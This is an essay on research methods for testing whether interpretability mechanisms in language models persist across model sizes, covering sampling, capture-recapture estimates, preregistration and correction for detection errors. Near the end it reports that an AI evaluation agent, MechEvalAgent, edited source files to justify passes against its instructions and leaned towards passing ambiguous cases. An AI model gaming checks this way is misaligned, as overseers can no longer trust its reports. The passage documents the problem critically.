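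The researcher also chooses how many features there are to count. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared transcoders, dictionaries that imitate what an MLP does, with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries. In the smaller one, 57% of entries had more than one match in the larger, which suggests that the larger dictionary splits features instead of finding new ones. With a method that breaks up the model's weights, only 2.7% of parts had more than one match after an eightfold increase in their number. This lower figure may not mean less splitting, because these parts resembled each other little across runs of different sizes, so many may have had no match at all. If a researcher gives the large model a bigger dictionary, the model's coverage rate can fall just because there are more entries in the denominator.

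Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, compared feature dictionaries from Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They paired features by how similarly they responded to text, then scored how well the two sets lined up. The best pair of middle layers scored 0.73, while randomly paired features averaged under 0.04. This is good evidence of shared structure, but it doesn't show how many features the models share, because the one-to-one matching gives every feature in the smaller set a partner, even if nothing in the other model resembles it.

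### Searching from both ends

To measure coverage as well as persistence, separate teams, or separate runs of an automated method, can use any of these frames to analyse each size without seeing the other's results:

1. An organiser writes down the sampling rule and the criterion for a match before anyone starts.
2. One team analyses the small model and another analyses the large one.
3. Each team submits a final list of mechanisms, with the evidence for each.
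4. A third group matches the lists without knowing which model each came from.
5. The researchers take every unmatched mechanism and look for it in the other model.

Suppose the small-model team lists 20 mechanisms, the large-model team lists 50, and 8 match. In step 5, the researchers find 4 of the small model's other 12 in the large model, and 7 of the large model's other 42 in the small one. Then

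persistence rate = (8 + 4) ÷ 20 = 60%

coverage rate = (8 + 7) ÷ 50 = 30%.

Without step 5 the figures would be 40% and 16%, because a shared mechanism would count only if both teams happened to find it. Blind search alone therefore understates continuity. Step 5 brings back template search, and with it chance matches, but the search now runs in both directions and only after the teams have fixed their lists.

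Dividing persistence by coverage also gives the ratio of the large model's mechanisms to the small model's. Here, 60 ÷ 30 = 2, so the large model must have twice as many. This doesn't require listing every mechanism, but it does assume that the mechanisms listed for each model are a fair sample.

Training one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once would remove the need for separate teams. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the standard crosscoder as biased towards shared features, and tests a design that reserves 10% of the dictionary for those features so that the rest can specialise. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found many features that the crosscoder classed as shared even though their directions in the two models had almost nothing in common. These labels could still be right, because separately trained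 models need not use the same coordinates, but they need an independent check.

Transferring a small model's dictionary to a large one has a similar limitation. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps between the internal states of two models in the same family. A dictionary transferred upwards in this way can detect only directions in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's internal state, so it misses whatever the large model does outside that subspace.

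Chen and colleagues also joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other, and compared the hybrid's prediction error with that of the model that supplied the late layers. For Gemma-2, the error rose by 39% when the small model supplied the early layers, and by 8.3% when the large model did. This could mean that the large model contains most of what the small one uses but not the reverse, which is the pattern of high persistence and low coverage. A poor map between the models may also account for part of the gap, because the small-to-large hybrid did clearly worse than either model alone. The small model's weaker predictions can raise the error too. In GPT-2, where the increases were 11% and 9.1%, they explain the whole 11%, since the small-to-large hybrid did almost exactly as well as the small model alone (3.08 against 3.07).

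Separate teams can share biases too. Interpretability researchers know about induction heads and will look for them, and two runs of the same automated method will miss the same kinds of mechanisms.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

A researcher can draw a fair sample even when some mechanisms are more likely to be selected than others, as long as the researcher knows each one's probability of selection. The researcher then weights each sampled mechanism by the inverse of that probability. A mechanism with a 1-in-10 chance of selection counts ten times, because it represents itself and nine similar mechanisms that the sample missed.

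Suppose the sampling rule picks common mechanisms with probability 1/2 and rare ones with probability 1/10, and yields 20 common and 6 rare. In the larger model, 18 of the common ones persist and 3 of the rare ones. The unweighted persistence rate is 21 ÷ 26 = 81%. The weighted rate is

(18 × 2 + 3 × 10) ÷ (20 × 2 + 6 × 10) = 66%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. One more match among the rare mechanisms would raise the weighted rate to 76%, and the 26 mechanisms are about as informative as 15 sampled with equal probability. Weighting also can't account for mechanisms that had no chance of being selected, such as those for tasks that nobody considered. And it can't correct the bias in the existing literature, because nobody knows how likely any researcher was to choose the indirect-object task.

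For behaviours drawn from ordinary text, the probabilities depend on how often each mechanism matters, which a researcher could estimate by checking the mechanism on fresh text. For dictionary features, Lim and colleagues offer a way to estimate how findable a feature is. They used six statistics from a single training run to predict whether a feature would recur in other runs. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction from all six statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often the feature is active. A version fitted on Pythia-70M did nearly as well on Pythia-410M as one fitted on Pythia-410M itself (82% against 83%). Ranking features is easier than assigning accurate probabilities, so researchers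 would have to check the predicted probabilities before using them as weights.

### Estimating how many mechanisms are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many of a second catch have marks. This is called capture-recapture, and two methods of finding mechanisms could play the part of the two catches. If one method finds 40 mechanisms in a model, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, then

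estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

The second method found 20 of the first method's 40 mechanisms, so it seems to find half of all mechanisms. The 30 it found should then be half of the total, which would be 60. Together the methods found 50 different mechanisms, so both missed an estimated 10.

This works only if finding a mechanism with one method doesn't make it more likely that the other will find it as well. If both methods favour easy mechanisms, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 40 easy mechanisms, which each method finds 80% of the time, and 60 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each method will find about 38 mechanisms and they will share about 26, which gives an estimate of

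38 × 38 ÷ 26 ≈ 55.

The true number is 100. The researchers would have found about 50 mechanisms and would believe that they were nearly finished.

The assumption that every feature is equally likely to be found can fail badly, as Paulo and Belrose's data show. Two of their Pythia-160M dictionaries, with 32,768 entries each, share 42% of their features. Treating these as two catches gives an estimate of 32,768 ÷ 0.42, or about 78,000 features. If each of those features had the same 42% chance of appearing in any dictionary, eight more dictionaries would miss only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, of the features in the first. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of features appeared in only one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found that some features reappear far more often than others. The average rate was about 75%, but most features returned in either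 nearly every run or almost none, and the unstable ones were active less often.

If the features that appear only once are real, the total is far above 78,000. But some are probably artefacts of training, which make the estimate too high. In the example with 40 and 30 mechanisms, if 10 of the first method's 40 were spurious, the estimate should have been 30 × 30 ÷ 20 = 45. Paulo and Belrose found that many of the one-off features had clear interpretations, so they can't all be dismissed, but a clear interpretation doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Capture-recapture can give a rough lower limit if researchers remove the artefacts first. It will be more useful if the two methods have different weaknesses, for example if one starts from behaviours and the other from weights.

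### Choosing tasks, families, sizes and seeds

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a partial precedent for choosing tasks deliberately. Its developers picked the indirect-object task and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because researchers had not. One kind needs only information given in the prompt, such as the colour of a box, and the other uses school science questions. The developers also keep a test set private so that researchers can't tune a method to it. For the indirect-object task, this set includes names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

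This is a better sample than four familiar tasks, but the tasks were not drawn at random, and the benchmark ranks methods without measuring whether mechanisms persist across model sizes. GPT-2 Small scored 92% on the indirect-object task and no more than 10% on any of the others, so a comparison across sizes that required every model to do the task would keep only the indirect-object task, the most familiar one. The benchmark's four main models also come from different families, so a difference between the largest and the smallest could be due to size or family.

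*MIB* also found that dictionary features were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating the quantities that a task depends on. Researchers choosing a sampling frame might therefore do best to use two and check whether the persistence rates agree.

A study of scale should compare sizes within a family, repeat the comparison in other families, and include at least two training runs at each size. If 80% of a small model's mechanisms recur in another run of the same size, and 60% recur in a larger model, only the drop from 80% to 60% could be an effect of size. Repeated runs are especially important for neurons, because Gurnee and colleagues found that few match even when only the seed differs. Each run should train the model itself from a different seed, since repeating only the dictionary's training, as Paulo and Belrose did, measures the noise in the method but not the variation between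 models.

Training large models more than once takes a lot of compute, so most designs will be compromises. If there is enough compute for twelve models, training two runs at each of two sizes in three families would probably be more informative than training twelve sizes of Pythia. This design could separate the effect of size from chance and check whether the effect holds in more than one family, though it couldn't show whether mechanisms disappear gradually or at one particular size.

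## Running the comparison and correcting its errors

Even with a fair sample of mechanisms, researchers can bias the persistence rate through the decisions they make when looking for each one in the larger model. They can limit this bias by committing to those decisions in advance and publishing every attempt. They can also measure how often their method makes mistakes and correct the rate for them.

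A study could run in this order:

1. Register the sampling rule, the exact models and the reasons for leaving any out.
2. Register the criterion for a match, its thresholds and the analysis.
3. Run the method on models known to have a mechanism (a positive control) and on models known to lack it (a negative control).
4. Search the larger models without changing the rules.
5. Publish the result of every attempt.

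The plan should list exclusions, because good reasons for them are easy to find later. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves Pythia-1B out of its comparison of model sizes. EleutherAI trained that model with a different numerical precision from the others, and it has 16 layers, while the next smaller and next larger models have 24. Both reasons are sound, but a researcher could also find them after seeing an awkward result from Pythia-1B.

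Researchers can choose thresholds on one model family and test them on another. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used Pythia to set thresholds for an internal sign that a capability is about to appear, then applied the same thresholds to two generations of OLMo models. All three of the paper's registered predictions held in both generations.

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) is the closest precedent for a registered test across model sizes. It measured how attention falls off with distance in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the result was ambiguous. A second registered test compared Pythia, OPT and GPT-2 at similar sizes and found that the apparent effect of scale was a difference between model families. Researchers could easily have left both results unpublished.

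If a positive control fails, we can't learn anything about the mechanism from that search. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, has a useful way to record this. The researchers mark each registered prediction in a ledger as passed, failed or unscoreable, and they never change an unscoreable prediction to passed or failed. Suppose a transfer study finds 55 of 100 mechanisms, fails to find 25, and can't score 20. The persistence rate among scored mechanisms is 55 ÷ 80 = 69%, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

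A matched random control tests only the chosen heads, so negative controls should also test the whole method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained dictionaries with versions that have some parameters frozen at random values. The trained ones reconstructed the model's activity significantly better in all 30 comparisons. On two tests closer to interpretability researchers' goals, predicting a concept from one feature and editing the model's behaviour, they did significantly better in only 41 of 60 comparisons. Each comparison used three training runs, so some real differences may have gone undetected. Still, if a partly random dictionary does nearly as well on a test, passing that test is weak evidence that a feature matches anything.

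### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, design and analysis before seeing the data. Its value as evidence depends on how the plan was recorded. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a timestamp only in a private repository, and *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) relies on local records. Both papers disclose this, but readers have to trust the dates. Two of the three studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) went further, using code that opened the test data only if the committed plan was present and unmodified.

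In a registered report, unlike in ordinary preregistration, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers run the study. If they accept it, the journal or conference commits to publishing the results whatever they are, provided that the researchers follow the plan or disclose any changes. The two terms are easy to confuse. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) treats them as synonyms, and *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people who debate preregistration often don't make clear whether anyone reviews the plan.

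The promise to publish matters because preregistration alone doesn't stop researchers from abandoning a study that finds nothing. Most of the null results that Franco and colleagues tracked never reached a reviewer, often because the researchers assumed nobody would publish them. A registered report removes that reason. Researchers may still simply move on, but in the version that *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) describes, the accepted plan is published immediately, so readers can count the studies that never reported results.

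Bell and Kampman point out that early review could also save compute, because reviewers can catch a flawed design before anyone runs it. But machine learning has had few places to submit such plans. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) reported that no journal in natural language processing was known to offer registered reports. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites NeurIPS workshops on preregistration held in 2020 and 2021. Several of the 2026 studies described here recorded their plans in code repositories, which involves no review and no promise to publish.

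### A prediction about Gemma that came out backwards

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, tested a prediction about the geometry of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Holonomy measures how far a set of reference directions turns when carried around a small closed loop. It is zero on a flat surface but not on a curved one such as a globe. Richards drew the loops in planes spanned by pairs of dictionary features and predicted more holonomy when both features were active at that point in the text than when only one was.

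He fixed these decisions before inspecting the measurements:

- The sample: 390 passages, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size he considered important.
- The threshold: a 25% change in holonomy.
- The analysis, including a fallback in case the planes were too different to compare fairly.
- The verdicts: a prediction is corroborated if its whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, falsified if the interval lies below it, and inconclusive if the interval crosses it. If a fair comparison is impossible, it is undefined.

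He revised the design once, before seeing any experimental data. He had estimated the measurements' variability at the wrong place in the model, so he estimated it again on reserved passages and recalculated the sample size.

The planes with two active features had about 26% less holonomy (95% confidence interval 14% to 36%). Richards published this reversal along with a second falsified prediction and a third that he declared undefined. He describes himself as an independent researcher, and he ran the model on an Apple computer. So a researcher doesn't need a large laboratory to preregister an interpretability study and publish a result that contradicts the prediction.

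Richards calls the reduction material, but his rules set a threshold only for an increase, at 25%. The equivalent threshold for a decrease would be 20%, since a 20% fall undoes a 25% rise. The confidence interval includes decreases smaller than 20%, so the data show a decrease but not that it is large enough to be material by his standard.

The cause is also unclear. He chose strongly active pairs for one group, while every pair in the other included an inactive feature, so the groups differ in both activation strength and the number of active features. After the main analysis, he found that a distortion in the measurement was associated with about 40% of the variation in the gap between the groups. He could not run a planned check on whether the loops were in unusual regions, because it needed far more than 390 passages in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

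Richards acknowledges these problems of interpretation. Preregistration prevented him from adjusting the analysis to suit the prediction, but it couldn't improve the comparison he had chosen. A reviewer who saw the plan before the study ran could have objected to the control group and worked out that the check would fail. The study concerns geometry at one layer of one model, so it is evidence about how to run a study, not about whether mechanisms persist.

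### Correcting for detection errors

Even if researchers follow the plan exactly, their method will miss some mechanisms and report others that are absent. Two figures describe these errors:

- Sensitivity: the share of mechanisms present in the larger model that the method finds.
- Specificity: the share of absent mechanisms that it correctly reports as absent.

The calculation for loose and strict criteria used the same two kinds of error to get from the true persistence rate to the measured one. Working backwards from a measured rate q, the true rate p is

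p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose researchers measure a persistence rate of 70%. If the method has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the true rate is 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 86%. If its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.6, the true rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.55 = 55%. The measured rate is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second. These error rates are invented, since nobody seems to have measured them for any method of matching mechanisms across model sizes.

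### Error rates from models with built-in mechanisms

To measure the error rates, researchers need models whose mechanisms they already know. Circuits mapped by hand are an unreliable reference. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested a published circuit for completing Python documentation in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). The circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 34% of the time, and circuits from three of four automated methods did slightly better on average.

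Models built to carry out a specified computation provide a better answer key. Geng and colleagues used ten small transformers from InterpBench, a public collection of such models. The built-in circuits reproduced 97–100% of the models' answers.

To calibrate a transfer study, researchers could build pairs of models that differ in size, some with the same mechanism and some with different mechanisms for the same task, such as the Clock and Pizza methods of adding numbers. They would then run the whole procedure, including the blind matching, without knowing which pairs shared a mechanism. The procedure's sensitivity would be the share of same-mechanism pairs they matched, and its specificity would be the share of different-mechanism pairs they rejected.

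This would take many pairs. If the method matched 8 of 10 same-mechanism pairs, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With a measured persistence rate of 70% and a specificity of 90%, the true persistence rate could then be anywhere from 69% to 100%. If the method matched 80 of 100 pairs, the range for the true rate would narrow to 78–99%. Both ranges for the true rate ignore uncertainty in the measured rate and the specificity.

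Even a built-in mechanism can be hard to write down as a circuit. One InterpBench model comes with a graph of 30 connections, but Geng and colleagues needed 587 to reproduce the same computation in their own format. A search that found exactly the original 30 would score either perfectly or very poorly on component overlap, depending on which version the researcher used as the answer key.

### Whether the error rates hold in large models

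Error rates from small, purpose-built models may be too optimistic for language models trained on ordinary text. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size that automated methods had found in the same model. They checked which circuit in each pair better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts, and which had the higher faithfulness score, based on how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They counted a misranking when the circuit that was worse at reproducing the answers had the higher score.

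| Method that found the circuits | Misranked pairs, built-in mechanisms | Misranked pairs, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| ACDC, which removes connections one at a time | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep | 16.2% | 13.2% |
| All four | 8.7% | 18.0% |

Overall, misranking was about twice as common in the pretrained models as in the built ones. But it was almost ten times as common for EAP with integrated gradients, the method Tigges and colleagues used, and slightly less common for Edge-SP. Researchers therefore can't estimate the error rate in pretrained models by multiplying the rate in built models by a standard factor. Geng and colleagues caution that the two groups of models also differ in their tasks and in the circuits available for comparison.

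Most of these misrankings had little practical effect. In the pretrained models, the higher-scoring circuit reproduced on average 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points fewer of the model's answers, depending on the method. On the indirect-object task, one percentage point is three answers out of 300, so some of the misrankings may be due to noise in the test prompts.

Noise is unlikely to explain all of the misrankings. Geng and colleagues selected 100 that recurred on new prompts, then restored some of the normal signals that the evaluation had replaced. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made the better circuit score higher, again on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, so this result is less impressive than it sounds, but it is still good evidence that disrupting the rest of the model can distort a circuit's score.

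Misranking rates also depend on how researchers disrupt the rest of the model. The figures in the table come from replacing its activity with activity from other prompts. When Geng and colleagues replaced it with zeros, the overall misranking rates rose to 28.9% and 41.2%. A registered plan should therefore specify which replacement to use.

A misranking rate describes a choice between two circuits in one model, so it is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity. The study also can't show whether errors grow with size, because none of its models was larger than GPT-2 Small. But it does give a reason to doubt that error rates transfer. Suppose built models give a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, but the method makes twice as many errors of each kind in a large model. If researchers measured a rate of 50% in large models, they would calculate a true rate of 57%, but the true rate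 would be 75%.

Detection can also vary between large models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied errors in which a model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, partway through a calculation. Five models from different families chose the sign late in the network. Subtracting one direction from the internal state reversed 13 of 14 held-out errors on one calculus task in Llama-3.3-70B, but almost none in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in Phi-4, where about 15 layers help write the sign. A researcher who calibrated this intervention on Llama would overestimate its sensitivity in Phi-4.

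If a method becomes less sensitive as models grow, applying one correction to every size will create a false trend. Suppose that 60% of mechanisms persist in both a medium and a large model and that specificity is 0.9 in both, but sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Researchers would measure 58% persistence in the medium model and 40% in the large one. They need error rates for each size, but nobody has a good way to get them for the largest models. Training a large model to use a chosen mechanism might help, but researchers would then have to confirm that it had learned the intended one.

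### How many mechanisms to sample

For a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points, researchers need about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² = 96

independent mechanisms. The 0.5 is the least favourable rate, and a persistence rate further from 50% needs slightly fewer. But mechanisms from the same task are likely to persist or disappear together. If they come in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.3, the standard correction multiplies the requirement by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, which gives about 211 mechanisms from 42 or 43 tasks.

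Detection errors raise the number again, because the correction divides the margin by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) as well.

| Sensitivity and specificity (invented) | Margin with 96 independent mechanisms | Independent mechanisms for a 10-point margin | In clusters of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10 points | 96 | 211 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 14 points | 196 | 431 |
| 0.95 and 0.6 | 18 points | 317 | 698 |

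Improving the method may therefore save more work than enlarging the sample. The table's figures assume that the error rates are known exactly, so the real requirements are higher.

Measuring a difference between two rates can take more mechanisms than measuring one rate. If 80% of mechanisms persist between training runs and 60% persist between model sizes, researchers would need about 80 independent mechanisms in each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop from 70% to 60% would take about 350 in each. These calculations apply to one pair of models at a time, so a study of several model families needs a sample from each.

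### Rerunning studies with MechEvalAgent

Testing hundreds of mechanisms would take a lot of work, and AI agents might be able to do some of it. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, a system that uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to rerun interpretability studies and check whether their findings hold on new models. The researchers tested it on 30 sets of research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of these, half by replicating known results and half by exploring open questions. The other ten were repositories from human-written projects, including Gurnee and colleagues' work on universal neurons.

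Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure. Two-thirds of the outputs came from AI agents, so this is not a failure rate for published papers. The rule was also strict, since MechEvalAgent evaluated each output three times and an item had to pass every time. At least ten items counted towards reproducibility. If ten items each had an independent 90% chance of passing, about 65% of outputs would still fail at least one. One item penalised code that duplicated earlier code, which doesn't prevent anyone from reproducing a result. On that item, MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers only 30–40% of the time, compared with over 80% overall.

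The generalizability results look much better, but they are weak evidence of transfer. A finding passed the new-model check if MechEvalAgent confirmed it on at least one example in another model, and the agent could try up to three times to find a suitable model or example. If only 30% of models had the mechanism, three independent tries would find at least one that did 66% of the time. Sometimes the agent checked only something general, such as whether early layers played a similar role, which the human reviewers considered insufficient.

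All the generalizability failures were in human-written repositories. The researchers attribute this partly to demonstration code written for particular architectures, while the tasks they gave AI agents were less tied to one design. So the pattern doesn't show that AI agents' findings transfer better. The researchers also warn that a result can pass these checks and still not transfer to other models.

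MechEvalAgent would be more useful for measuring persistence if researchers gave it a fixed list of models and a registered criterion, and counted every attempt. It took about an hour per human-written repository, compared with 3.35 hours for human reviewers. At those speeds, 211 reruns would take the agent about 210 hours and people about 700. Transfer studies would probably take longer, because adapting a circuit search to a new model is harder than confirming one example.

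People would still have to check its work. In early runs, it sometimes edited source files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this, so the researchers restricted its access to files. It also tended to resolve ambiguous cases in favour of passing, which in a transfer study would inflate the persistence rate. The evidence that it agrees with people is limited, because only one person reviewed each output and all three reviewers had co-written the paper.

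### Compute and closed models

The comparison requires compute as well as labour. In a model with 675 billion parameters, Agarwal and colleagues observed that 39 of 51 sign errors arose late in the network, but causal tests took too much compute. A registered study could run searches that need little compute on the whole sample and causal tests on a random subset, then use the subset to estimate how often the searches are wrong. It would still need enough compute for the causal tests on the subset.

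Outside researchers usually can't inspect the internal activity of closed models. They would have to ask the developer either to run the registered plan and publish every result or to give independent researchers access. Otherwise, the persistence rate will describe only open models.

Models can also change or become hard to identify. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends registering the exact model version, and for open models the exact file of weights, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. This would have prevented the uncertainty over which GPT-2 Xu tested. Even openly available models can cause delays. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of dictionary features, amended its plan, replacing Gemma-2-2B with Pythia-160M because Gemma required manual acceptance of a licence.

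### Objections to fixing a plan in a young field

A more fundamental objection is that interpretability researchers don't yet know which measures work, so a fixed plan may commit them to a bad one. This happened in *HiPACE*, which registered a prediction that two measures would correlate negatively and found a positive correlation of 0.41. The researchers then discovered that one of the measures was confounded, so the registered test didn't answer their question. Without a plan, though, they could have quietly switched measures and reported whichever one supported their prediction.

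Researchers can also change their plans openly. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) records seven versions of its plan. After an early test, it fixed rules for the next experiments without rewriting the existing verdict. Of its 14 original predictions, 7 held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) added a Pythia comparison through a timestamped amendment before running that comparison, and labelled later controls as post hoc. For a study of persistence, it would make sense to develop the criterion on models outside the sample and register it only once it works there.

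Vaccaro also argues that preregistration matters more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can try many versions and report one. To demonstrate this, she tested whether language models show anchoring, a bias towards a number they have just seen, in 2,430 versions of an experiment. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Her examples concern models' behaviour rather than their circuits, but the argument applies equally to template searches, which are also quick to repeat.

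The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can run a study first and register it afterwards. Anyone can download Pythia and search it today, and no timestamp can prove that they haven't. Vaccaro suggests requiring researchers to disclose their pilot work, which relies on honesty but makes deception riskier. New models provide a stronger safeguard, because nobody can search a model that doesn't exist yet. *Natural Ungrokking* chose three random seeds before training, trained a model from each, and reports that the results have been left unexamined for a later registered test. A persistence study could do the same by registering its plan before training the models it will compare. Training small models would take little compute, but training large ones would probably be the most expensive part of the study.
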